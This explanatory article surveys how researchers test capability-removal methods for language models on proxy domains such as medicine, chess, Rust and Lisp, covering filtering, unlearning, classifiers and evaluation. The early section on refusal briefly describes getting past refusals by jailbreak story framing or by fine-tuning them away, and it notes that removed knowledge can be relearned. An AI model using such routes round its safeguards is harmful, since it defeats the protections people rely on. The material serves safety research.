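# Proxy domains for testing the removal of capabilities from language models

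## Why removal methods are tested on proxy domains

A proxy domain is a harmless or less harmful area of knowledge or skill that stands in for a hazardous one when researchers test a method for removing capabilities from language models. The hazardous capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, is called the target hazard. So far, researchers have often tested on proxies by trying to build models that lack knowledge of medicine, biology or Spanish and measuring how far they succeeded.

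A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm uses an enormous collection of text to adjust the model's parameters (or weights), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Developers then train the model further, or fine-tune it, on smaller, chosen sets of examples, for instance to turn it into a chat assistant. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives models capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly makes those capabilities usable. Models therefore acquire dangerous capabilities along with useful ones, without anyone having chosen them.

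### Refusal and removal

Developers usually deal with a dangerous capability by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines similar requests. This teaches the model to refuse but leaves the underlying capability in place. To use a harmless example, a model trained to refuse chess questions can still produce good moves, and a user may get them with a jailbreak, such as wrapping the question in a story about two grandmasters. A user who has a copy of the parameters can also fine-tune the refusals away. Removal aims to make the model play chess badly however the user asks.

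Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define removal roughly as leaving a system that neither exhibits nor retains the knowledge and behaviours in a set of example texts, the forget corpus, and that performs as before on unrelated tasks. They distinguish this from the older use of the same techniques for privacy, where a developer deletes the traces of particular records, such as one person's data. They consider privacy the most workable application because the developer can point to the data in question, but a capability has no such list of records.

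Anthropic has to get around refusals when it tests its Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. Anthropic also kept a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. Refusals lowered the scores on several weapons-related tests, so Anthropic took some of its results from an early snapshot of that version. This step makes sense only if the model that refuses still has the capability.

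The distinction also affects what a developer can claim about a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two arguments that a system is safe from misuse. A developer can argue from inability, using evaluations to show that the system lacks the capability to cause harm. If the developer can't show this, it accepts that the system has the capability and argues from red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find out how hard the capability is to reach. Refusal training supports only the argument from red teaming, but successful removal would support the argument from inability, provided the evaluations were good enough to detect any remaining capability.

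Shah and colleagues call complete removal ideal, but in April 2025 they judged that it had "so far remained elusive technically" and might damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. That judgement predates the two main pretraining studies in this section. Refusal training is still useful after removal, because a model can produce fluent nonsense about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford therefore took their models without medicine and also trained them to refuse medical questions.

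The matter has become more pressing with the models of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having "CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is the company's threshold for known, rather than novel, chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. The classification is partly a precaution, since Anthropic says of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. Its protections for models in this class include classifiers that screen exchanges in real time, access controls, a bug bounty for jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. These protections restrict access to the capability but do not remove it. Anthropic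 believes that they make the catastrophic risk low, "but still not negligible". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, of 10 September 2026, reported that the company said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

### Two families of removal method

Any removal method starts by dividing a model's capabilities into a forget domain, which the model should lose, and a retain domain, in which it should still perform well. If a developer wanted to remove chess, chess would be the forget domain and everything else would be the retain domain, including subjects that overlap with chess, such as draughts and the history of the Cold War.

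Post-hoc unlearning changes an already trained model. In the chess example, the developer would feed the finished model chess books and adjust its parameters until its predictions about chess go wrong, while checking that its predictions about other subjects stay right. The most direct technique is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make prediction errors on the forget text larger instead of smaller. Researchers more often use Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) as their standard of comparison. RMU works on the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. It pushes the representations of forget text towards a random vector and holds those of retain text where they were. Post-hoc methods need no new pretraining, but Barez and colleagues cite many earlier studies showing that a small amount of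 fine-tuning can bring the lost knowledge back.

The second family of methods intervenes during pretraining, before the capability has formed. The simplest is data filtering, in which the developer removes material about the forget domain from the training data, such as the chess columns in newspapers. Pretraining datasets are too large for people to sort, so a classifier (a smaller program trained to recognise the forget domain) selects what to remove, which can be whole documents or single tokens. Text that the filter misses can matter even in small amounts. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

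*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which trains the model on the chess columns but steers what it learns from them into a part of the network that the developer later deletes. The developer first reserves some of the network's components, which in one experiment were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. When the model trains on text with a forget label, the algorithm updates only the reserved parameters. When it trains on text with a retain label, the algorithm switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text without a confident label updates all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method is meant to cope with label noise, meaning errors in deciding which text belongs to the forget domain.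 With data filtering, the model learns chess from any chess column the filter misses, whereas under SGTM much of what it learns from that column may still end up in the reserved part.

Researchers judge both families largely by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6. A good result is a high loss on forget text with a loss on retain text close to that of the unfiltered baseline, the same model trained on all the data.

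Loss is convenient because it requires only a sample of text, not exam questions. But it can make a removal method look more effective than it is. A model may keep most of its knowledge of Spanish and still have a very high loss on Spanish text because the deletion made it assign very low probabilities to all Spanish words. Shilov and colleagues guarded against this in their bilingual experiment by fitting a correction to the scores of individual tokens before comparing losses. Rathi and Radford supplement loss with multiple-choice exams and free-form answers because filtering acts directly on the training loss, so a high loss on the filtered subject is expected.

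### Why researchers do not test on the hazard itself

The most obvious experiment would be to remove knowledge of biological weapons, but when a group trains its own models from scratch, they hardly have this knowledge to begin with. A removal experiment compares a filtered model with an unfiltered baseline. If the baseline does no better than random guessing on a test, the filtered model cannot do noticeably worse, and the experimenter learns nothing about the filter.

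Rathi and Radford say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities, so they removed medicine and tried to preserve biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest needed eight Nvidia H200 processors. In early trials, the smaller baseline models did too poorly on medical exams to show whether filtering had any effect. The 1.8-billion-parameter models also did poorly when trained on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to a more educational selection with more biomedical material. If models of this size struggle with medical exam questions, testing whether they could guide someone through a weapons project would be pointless.

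Shilov and colleagues used even smaller models. Their bilingual experiments used models of 8 to 64 million parameters, which they call "relatively small". The model from which they removed knowledge of biology was trained on English Wikipedia and had 254 million parameters, about a seventh as many as Rathi and Radford's largest. It probably had no hazardous skills to remove.

Cost matters most for pretraining methods, because every variant of a filter requires a new training run. To compare filtering tokens with filtering documents, Rathi and Radford trained a series of 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of all tokens removed. A researcher who studies post-hoc unlearning can start from a much larger model that another organisation has paid to train, and can test on questions closer to the hazard, such as those in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP).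 The small size of affordable models is therefore a strong reason to use a proxy in pretraining research, but a weaker one elsewhere.

Even with a larger budget, researchers could not safely publish the materials for a removal study on a dangerous capability. Such a study needs a forget corpus, a classifier that can pick out forget text, and test questions with correct answers. For a biological weapon, these would amount to a curated collection of dangerous text, a tool for finding more of it, and an answer key. A study of relearning would add instructions for restoring the capability. If researchers withheld these materials, other groups could not check the result or compare a new method on the same material. Medicine avoids this problem. Rathi and Radford measured loss on articles from PubMed, a public database of medical literature, and used existing medical exams. They could also print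 examples of their models' output. Both they and Shilov and colleagues released their code.

The hazard is also hard to measure, even for a company that has a capable model and can keep secrets. Anthropic's main evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from trials with people. Panels of experts and non-experts worked with the model across the stages of weapons development and scored its help. In a separate exercise on a defensive problem in crop disease, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours, and independent experts graded the results. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's assessment from outside, using public evidence, and singled out its dependence on evaluations that take so much human work. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

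Expert ratings are also noisy. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helps, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Ratings this far apart can still inform a broad judgement about one model, but they would be poorly suited to comparing a dozen versions of a filter, where the relevant differences may be small. Automated tests cost less, but their results can also be doubtful. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated biology tests, partly because it is not confident that high scores reflect designs that would work in a laboratory.

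Outside researchers also cannot ordinarily obtain the helpful-only version of a frontier model or its weights. A medical exam has none of these drawbacks, because anyone can download it, a computer can mark it in minutes, and the same questions can be reused on later models.

### From the proxy to the hazard

A study on a proxy domain provides direct evidence only about that domain. It may show that a filter left a model of 1.8 billion parameters poor at medicine and nearly as good as before at other subjects. But the people who might use the filter want to know about a far larger model and a different body of knowledge. Whether the result carries over depends largely on whether medicine is a "representative" proxy, as Rathi and Radford call it. The word implies that whatever made the filter work on medicine will also be present when the forget domain is dangerous.

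Shah and colleagues use similar reasoning when they discuss misuse testing. They describe a naive argument that if a developer's own testers cannot get a model to cause proxy harm, outsiders will not be able to cause actual harm. They add that this argument needs supplementing, for instance because a real attacker may try much harder than the testers did. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that has lost a hazardous capability might rebuild it by combining harmless facts that it kept. A medical exam could miss this if it mostly tests recall and the hazard depends more on combining facts. Whether such differences undermine the reasoning is an empirical question that proxy studies do not usually test. They assume that a method which removes the proxy domain will also remove the target hazard.

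## How a proxy domain is chosen

Researchers rarely write more than a few sentences about why they chose a proxy domain, but their reasons overlap. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined data filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining and gave three reasons for testing this method on medicine. Medicine is knowledge-intensive, models small enough for them to train show measurable medical ability, and biology is so closely related that worse performance there would show that the removal had spread beyond medicine.

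A capability is "knowledge-intensive" if, roughly, a model can learn it only from text about the domain. A model cannot work out the usual treatment for an illness from grammar and arithmetic, so removing the medical text should also remove most of the ability. Some other skills can be learned largely from indirect evidence. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld single skills from models of chess, molecular notation and web text. Their chess models learned much of how to answer a check from other positions, without direct training on such replies. A filter that looks weak on a skill of this kind might still work well on medicine.

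A usable proxy domain also needs a clear boundary, plenty of text, and content that is safe to publish. It needs existing tests that an affordable baseline model can pass, and a closely related domain where researchers can check whether the removal caused damage.

### A boundary that can be written down

The rule that separates forget text from retain text has to be explicit enough for other groups to repeat the work. If the rule is vague, researchers cannot tell whether a method failed or the labels were wrong. With data filtering, changing the rule later also requires pretraining the model again.

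Chess has about the cleanest boundary available. The main chess skill in Marosi and Antal's work, king safety, applies whenever the side to move is in check, which happens on about 7% of boards, and a short program can identify every case. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used the 48 existing topic categories in Simple Stories, a synthetic collection of two million children's stories, to set their boundary. They picked four categories alphabetically, including "Alien Encounters", so that no one could accuse them of choosing topics that suited their method.

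Medicine takes more work to define. Glarou and Jaggi wrote out what counts as medical and had a language model sort web documents into five classes: medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology and other. They checked the model against 300 documents they had labelled by hand, and it reached an F1 score of 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of documents marked medical that were medical, and recall, the share of medical documents that were marked medical. A perfect score is 1, so the model misclassified some documents even with a carefully written definition.

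*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) shows how widely the share of text counted as hazardous can vary when no boundary has been written down. Lee and colleagues worked with the biology part of WMDP and its accompanying collection of papers. Rather than remove the hazardous knowledge, they trained models to give hazardous answers only after a special token, which the provider withholds from users, and to refuse otherwise. To decide which sentences were hazardous, they scored each one by whether its wording was closer to a set of keywords about manipulation or to a set about clinical care. A strict threshold marked 25% of the sentences as hazardous, and a loose one marked 86%. They chose a threshold that marked 40.5%, which matched the hazard level of their training questions. They list this keyword method as a limitation and add that the line between hazardous and benign differs from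 one deployment to another.

The boundary between forget and retain text can also be sharp because the two differ in style and layout rather than subject. If all the forget text consists of scientific papers and all the retain text of web pages, a model may appear to have lost a subject when it has mostly lost the style and layout of papers. Roland and colleagues took their cybersecurity text from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, so they put general arXiv papers into the retained data and processed both sets in the same way.

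### Tests that already exist

Medicine has unusually many ready-made tests, which let research groups compare results. Rathi and Radford used MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams; MedQA-USMLE, which has clinical questions in the style of the United States licensing exam; and the medical subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. They also used HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that people commonly search for, to examine the models' free-form answers.

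The topics in the three exams used as tests mostly determined what counted as medicine. The filter and the tests therefore target the same material, but the forget domain also reflects the examiners' view of what matters in medicine.

Tests written by other people can also reveal errors in the researchers' own classifier. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the classifier that selected the training data also sorted the held-out web documents used to measure the effect. They warn that the same mistakes may affect both sets. If the classifier doesn't recognize dentistry as medical, for instance, dental text stays in the training data but is left out of the medical test set, so the filter looks more effective than it is. An exam written by somebody else may still include dental questions.

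Where no exam exists, a program can sometimes do the marking. For king safety, Marosi and Antal measured competence as

q = p(legal escapes) / [p(legal escapes) + p(moves that leave the king in danger)],

where each p is the total probability that the model gives to moves of that kind. A model that always prefers a legal escape scores close to 1. For the programming language Rust, they gave a 7-billion-parameter model 212 function-writing tasks, sampled 2,120 completions and counted how many compiled, meaning that the standard software for turning Rust code into a working program accepted them. This is cheap and objective, though code can compile and still do the wrong thing.

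Rathi and Radford are dissatisfied with the tests that unlearning researchers have built. Some, such as WMDP, require capabilities that appear only in large models. Others, such as TOFU, which uses invented facts, mostly test whether a model has forgotten particular pieces of knowledge rather than lost a capability. Medical exams at least include questions that require some reasoning about a case, but they were not designed to test capability removal.

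### A baseline that scores well above chance

An exam is useful only if the unfiltered baseline can do reasonably well on it. On a four-option test, guessing gives 25% on average, and the standard error of a guesser's score on n questions is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n).

The virology section of MMLU has 166 four-choice questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Complete removal would lower the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. That is a drop of about 40 points from a baseline of 65%, but only about five points from a baseline of 30%, and luck could produce much of a five-point drop.

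In Rathi and Radford's study, only the largest baseline did well enough for the exams to be useful, and only after the switch to more educational web text. Rathi and Radford also taught their largest models how to take an exam by fine-tuning them on about 122,000 examples, mostly multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds rose from 23% to 66%. Without this step, a model might have scored low on the medical exams only because it did not understand the format.

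Glarou and Jaggi, whose largest model had 1.03 billion parameters, recorded the loss on the text of the correct answer, given the question, which is a more sensitive measure than counting correct choices. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 1% to 5% while a wrong answer stays at 20%. The model's exam score does not change, but its loss falls. Measuring loss therefore makes medicine usable as a proxy in models that would fail the exam. But a measurable difference in loss may make no difference to what a user could get from the model.

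Researchers who start from a finished model can more easily get a good enough baseline. Lee and colleagues used five open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which scored between 64.6% and 79.2% on WMDP's biology questions before any intervention. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has fewer parameters than Rathi and Radford's largest model, but its developer presumably trained it on far more text than Rathi and Radford used. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model is good enough to serve as a baseline.

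### A neighbour that shows collateral damage

Crude removal tends to damage the knowledge closest to the forget domain, and an average over all retained text can hide that damage. Rathi and Radford call biology a "canary" for this reason. They measured loss on biology preprints separately from loss on papers in physics, philosophy and other distant fields.

A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows why the separate measurement matters. They compared two versions of their method in a 113-million-parameter model. In the first, ordinary training and removal each kept their own running statistics of past updates, which the training algorithm uses to set the size of the next update. In the second, they shared one set of statistics. Loss on general retained text was almost the same in both, 0.02 below the unfiltered baseline in the first and 0.01 below it in the second. But loss on biology text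 rose by 0.57 in the first and by 25.6 in the second, a difference in harm that measuring only general text would have missed.

Testing several neighbouring domains at increasing distances is more informative than testing one. Lee and colleagues treated the virology questions in MMLU as the nearest domain to WMDP's biology questions, general biology as a more distant one, and subjects outside science and technology as the furthest. This let them see how far the effects spread, although the virology set had only 166 questions.

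Roland and colleagues' main measure of retained performance is a less specific one, a single loss on the core data, which mixes web text, scientific papers and code. If removing the programming language Lisp harmed a handful of similar languages, that loss might barely change. A proxy can have suitable neighbours that the experimenter does not measure separately.

### Enough text

A removal study needs forget text to teach the baseline the domain and to provide examples for the classifier. For the final measurement, it needs forget text that the model has not seen, and a relearning test requires still more.

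Medicine has enough text for filtering, gradient ascent, testing and relearning. Glarou and Jaggi ranked the documents in their web corpus by medical content and removed the top-ranked ones, which held 20% of all tokens. They used the most medical 5% of the corpus for gradient ascent and separate text from PubMed papers for testing and relearning. Rathi and Radford's classifier labeled at least one token as medical in about 77% of the documents in their corpus.

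Text from rarer domains needs to be sampled more often during training. Roland and colleagues had about 40 million tokens for each of four removal domains (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp), or about 0.25% of their 16 billion tokens of core data. They trained on these texts three or four times as often as their size alone would have warranted. Scarcity makes an experiment harder, but it may also bring it closer to some real uses. They chose Lisp partly because it is rare, since they wanted a stand-in for a niche or proprietary collection of code.

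### Content that is safe to publish

Medicine meets this requirement easily. The answers that Rathi and Radford printed include one on how adults usually get botulism, in which even the unfiltered model gave only ordinary advice about contaminated food.

Roland and colleagues took their virology texts from Europe PMC, a public repository of life-science papers, so the individual papers were already available. But the researchers also point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons. A tool that finds and ranks such papers therefore deserves more caution than one that finds Lisp code.

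WMDP's creators reviewed its questions and removed sensitive ones before release. Lee and colleagues nevertheless identified 142 questions whose correct answers were "actionable" under their grading scheme, which uses language models to look for details such as procedures or quantities. The scheme flags such details rather than usable plans, so these answers would not necessarily help an attacker. However, the finding suggests that whether a test close to the hazard is safe to publish remains a matter of judgement.

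### The proxies in use compared

The ratings below are judgements based on what each domain offers, not scores from any study. In the baseline column, "partly" means that the ability can be measured in small models only through their loss, or that researchers must start from a stronger model than they could train themselves. Invented facts get a "yes" there because researchers can deliberately teach them to the baseline model.

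| Proxy | Clear boundary | Existing tests | Able baseline | Nearest retained domain | Enough text | Safe to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Partly | Yes | Partly | Biology | Yes | Yes |
| Wikipedia biology | Partly | Yes | Partly | Medicine, chemistry | Partly | Yes |
| Spanish in bilingual stories | Yes | No | Partly | English stories | Yes | Yes |
| Invented facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other invented facts | Partly | Yes |
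| Chess rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other chess positions | Yes | Yes |
| Rust | Yes | Yes | Partly | Similar languages | Yes | Yes |
| Lisp | Yes | Partly | Partly | Other languages | Partly | Yes |
| Virology | Partly | Partly | Partly | Medicine, biology | Partly | Partly |
| WMDP | No | Yes | Partly | Harmless biology and computing | Partly | Partly |

### Clean boundaries and entangled hazards

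Chess rules score best in the table, but few people would expect a developer to learn much from them about removing knowledge of biological weapons. This is partly because the criteria favor domains with clear boundaries. A boundary is easy to draw when the forget domain has its own vocabulary and kind of text, as Spanish does, but hazardous knowledge in biology shares its terms, concepts and facts with legitimate science. A method could succeed on Spanish largely by suppressing Spanish words, and a similar approach would not work on a hazard whose words all appear in ordinary textbooks.

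Lee and colleagues tried to measure this overlap. They recorded a 14-billion-parameter model's internal representation of each question, a list of 5,120 numbers, just before the model answered. They reduced these representations to two dimensions and drew a region around 90% of the WMDP biology questions. The region also contained 43% of the ordinary virology questions. This figure is only a rough guide, because questions that are far apart in 5,120 dimensions can land close together in two, but it is consistent with the difficulty they had deciding which sentences were hazardous.

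Medicine is a compromise as a proxy domain. It shares much of its vocabulary with biology, so a filter has to do more than recognise unusual words, but people can still write a workable definition of it. Virology is closer to the hazard, but it is harder to define clearly, and researchers are less free to publish work on it.

Medicine is a convenient proxy because web corpora contain so much of it, but this also makes it unlike a particular weapon, about which detailed text is probably scarce. Artificial domains also allow controls that are unavailable in natural ones. Marosi and Antal wanted to know whether a model that quickly learned replies to check in chess, having never trained on them, was already prepared for that skill or had become a fast learner in general. They built a false rule by consistently swapping the labels of the moves. Untrained models needed almost exactly as much data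 to learn the false rule as the true one, so the comparison was fair. The same control isn't available for medicine because nobody has a false version that is as hard to learn as the real one.

One approach is to use several proxies for different purposes. Roland and colleagues started with children's stories and then moved to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Marosi and Antal used chess to work out the relationships in detail and then looked for the same relationships in web text. A method that succeeds in a tidy domain must still be tested in a messier one, but if it fails in the tidy domain, there is little reason to spend money on the second test.

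### A worked example: finding software flaws

As a hypothetical example, suppose a group wants to test methods for removing the ability to find software flaws, a skill that attackers use to break into systems and defenders use to repair them. The group can afford to pretrain models of one or two billion parameters, and it is considering medicine, Lisp and Rust as proxy domains.

Medicine has the best exams and by far the most previous work to compare with. Its boundary is harder to draw than that of a programming language, but the group could reuse a published definition. The main objection is that medicine's neighbouring field is biology, and damage to biology is weak evidence of whether removing flaw-finding would make a model worse at ordinary programming, which is what a developer would most want to know. Medical exams also reward recall more than flaw-finding does, because someone looking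 for a flaw has to follow what a program does step by step.

Lisp improves on this because the group can identify most Lisp files by their file type, publish all its materials and measure damage to other programming languages. But Lisp code is scarce, so the group would probably have to repeat the available files during training, as Roland and colleagues did with theirs. To measure Lisp ability, it would also have to rely mainly on loss or write its own programming tasks. Lisp also looks different enough from most other languages that a filter could succeed just by recognising the notation.

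Rust has the same clear boundary for whole files, although short pieces of Rust also appear in forum posts and tutorials. More text is available for Rust than for Lisp, and testing the model on close relatives such as C++ would reveal collateral damage. The compiler provides an automatic test that is unusually relevant because it rejects many programs that handle memory unsafely. To write Rust that compiles, a model must avoid some of the mistakes that attackers look for. However, Marosi and Antal measured the compile rate in a 7-billion-parameter model, and an unfiltered model a quarter of that size might produce too little working code to show a difference. The group should train one unfiltered model first to check. If that model produces too little working code, the group can use loss on Rust code for its small models and save the compiler test for a larger one.

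Rust is the best of the three for this purpose, with C++ and other languages measured separately as neighbouring domains. The group might still run its method once on medicine to see whether an odd result came from the method or from the choice of Rust.

Even so, removing a language differs from removing an activity like flaw-finding, which people carry out in every language. A model without Rust could still learn to find flaws from C++ code. Finding the parts of a program that make it slow might be a closer proxy. This skill is harmless, it requires similar step-by-step reading of code, and a computer can check the answer by timing the program. But advice about speed is scattered through programming books, code comments and discussions of other problems. The group would lose the clear boundary that made Rust attractive, because it would have to decide passage by passage which advice belonged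 to the forget domain.

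## Marking medicine off from biology

Medicine and biology share many topics, so anyone who wants to remove medicine from a model but keep biology has to decide where to draw the line. Rathi and Radford's line shifted slightly at each step as they wrote a definition of medicine, used an automatic procedure to turn it into labels on single tokens, and trained a classifier on those labels to sort the whole pretraining corpus.

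### What counts as medicine

The definition focuses on information that could be useful in a clinical context. It consists of two lists.

| Medicine, to be removed | Not medicine, to be kept |
|---|---|
| Clinical information, symptoms, diagnoses, treatments | Psychiatry, mental illness, psychology |
| Medical and pharmaceutical industries | Public health and epidemiology |
| Medical devices and procedures | Pregnancy and childcare |
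| Human physiology | Healthcare policy and education |
| Virology, immunology, pathology, disease | Non-medical biochemistry and genetics |
| Neurology and neurological disorders | Animal behaviour and cognition |
| Medical genetics | Wellness and meditation |
| | Cosmetic surgery |
| | Everyday references to anatomy |

A medical school would not divide the subject this way, since psychiatrists and obstetricians also treat patients. Some topics are included because of the three exams that shaped the definition. For example, virology and medical genetics are two of the six subjects in the medical part of MMLU.

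The exams do not explain all of the exclusions. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects about 193,000 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for them. The questions cover 21 subjects, and the list in *Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Classification of Medical Subjects* (2024) includes psychiatry, obstetrics and gynaecology, and preventive and social medicine. One of the three exams therefore tests subjects that the filter is not meant to remove. A filtered model could answer a question about childbirth correctly even if the filter worked as intended.

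Even so, Rathi and Radford could start from a subject that examiners had already defined. A developer who wants to remove a hazardous capability must work out what an attacker would need to know before anyone can write a test for it.

### Virology on both sides of the line

Medicine, as Rathi and Radford define it, includes virology, which makes it close to the biological hazard it stands for. A filter for medicine would therefore remove some of the same text as a filter for biological weapons. BlueDot Impact's *data filtration* also uses virology as its example of dual-use knowledge.

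Rathi and Radford put all of virology in the forget domain. Lee and colleagues treated it as their nearest retained domain, so a lower score on the same MMLU virology questions would count as success in the first study and unintended damage in the second. Like Lee and colleagues, a developer concerned about weapons would probably want to keep ordinary virology for vaccine researchers and withhold only a small part of the subject. Removing all of virology does not test whether a filter can remove only that part. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering with a classifier is hard to get right for dual-use information.

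The training data also still includes non-medical biochemistry and genetics, which are close to the hazardous knowledge. A real forget domain in biology might have to include parts of both.

### From features to labels

To filter single tokens, Rathi and Radford needed examples of tokens already marked as medical or not. Labelled documents are fairly easy to find or generate, but hardly anyone labels text word by word. They solved this with a sparse autoencoder, which researchers normally use to study what goes on inside a model.

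A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal representation of a token as a combination of features. It has thousands of features, but only a few are active for any one token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. Rathi and Radford mention one feature that responds to references to health and medical information in general, and another that responds to research data on a single drug, Galafold.

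Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for the layer 31 representations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. They found that later layers gave better features for labelling, and they suspect that this is because the model separates medicine from biology more clearly in those layers.

They produced the labels in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a short description of what each feature responds to.
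2. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each description and judged whether the feature was medical. Rathi and Radford also scored how well the descriptions fitted and discarded features that scored below 0.9. About 600 medical features remained.
3. A program marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four standard deviations or more above their mean.
4. The program then marked any token next to a medical one if at least one medical feature was active on it at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

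The third step requires two features because one is unreliable. Some descriptions are poor, and a general health feature may also respond to a passage of plain biochemistry. The high threshold has a further effect, which a simplified case makes visible. Suppose a feature is either on, with a value of 1, or off, with a value of 0, and is on for a share p of all tokens. Its mean is then p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so an active token reaches the threshold only if

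1 ≥ p + 4√(p(1 − p)),

which holds when p is at most 1/17, or about 6%. Real features vary in strength, but the rule works in the same direction for them. It favours rare, specific features over those that respond to a large part of all text.

The fourth step marks neighbouring words because medical knowledge comes in phrases. In "insert the catheter", for example, Rathi and Radford want all three words marked. Suppose that "catheter" passes the strict test and that one medical feature is weakly active on each of the other two words. The program marks "catheter" first, then "the", then "insert", and stops at the next word on which no medical feature is active. The test for neighbours is so lenient that a label can spread too far along a sentence. Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and describe the labels as mostly good but still noisy.

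This procedure applies the written definition only indirectly, because Claude Sonnet 4 judged descriptions of features rather than passages of text. Leaving out pregnancy therefore means leaving out features whose descriptions concern pregnancy. A passage about high blood pressure in pregnancy would probably still activate features for blood pressure and medication, and the program would mark some of its words. Rathi and Radford also print a labelled document about how to allocate two vaccines in an epidemic. Epidemiology is on the list of subjects to keep and immunology on the list to remove, so the definition does not settle how to label this document.

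### A classifier that reads in both directions

Running a nine-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled only a sample and trained a less compute-intensive classifier to imitate the labels. They drew 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 documents. About three quarters of the documents were academic or literary texts, from sources such as PubMed, the biology repository bioRxiv and Project Gutenberg, and the rest were web pages.

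Classifying a token often requires the words on both sides of it. "Virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, and the deciding word may come later in the sentence. An ordinary language model processes text only from left to right, so Rathi and Radford trained two small models, one for each direction, and joined their representations of each token. A linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in a representation by learned weights and adds them up, then gave each token a medical score.

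They judged the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated over tokens instead of documents. The validation set resembled the training sample, while the test set contained only pages from FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text they used to train their main models.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing model | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
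| Small model that fills in hidden words | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pair reading in opposite directions | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Same pair, trained half on PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Final pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Using a pair of models to read text in both directions produced the largest single gain on the test set. The final pair's combined size is slightly larger than ModernBERT-large, but the smallest pair had already outperformed that model with less than a third as many parameters. Adding medical papers slightly raised the validation score but slightly lowered the test score, so the evidence that it helped is weak.

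The final score of 0.894 measures agreement with the automatic labels. No person checked the test tokens, so a classifier that labeled a token correctly would be marked wrong if the autoencoder procedure had mislabeled it. Rathi and Radford hoped the classifier would learn the general pattern behind the labels without copying every error, and said that a good classifier would not score perfectly.

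For comparison, they trained a probe on the same pair of models to classify whole documents, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4. It reached an F1 of 0.941 on the test set. The F1 scores of this probe and the token classifier don't show which is the better filter, because they measure agreement with different labels on different tasks.

### Why documents and tokens give different results

The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but the autoencoder procedure marked only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of all documents, and these made up more than a tenth of the tokens in 37% of all documents.

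In an illustrative corpus of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, 180 documents are flagged, and all of these are assumed to be more than a tenth medical. Another 190 are more than a tenth medical but are not flagged, 400 contain a smaller amount of medicine, and 230 contain none. The published figures do not give the average medical share in the two middle groups, so the table uses assumed values of 20% and 3%.

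| Documents | Number | Medical tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
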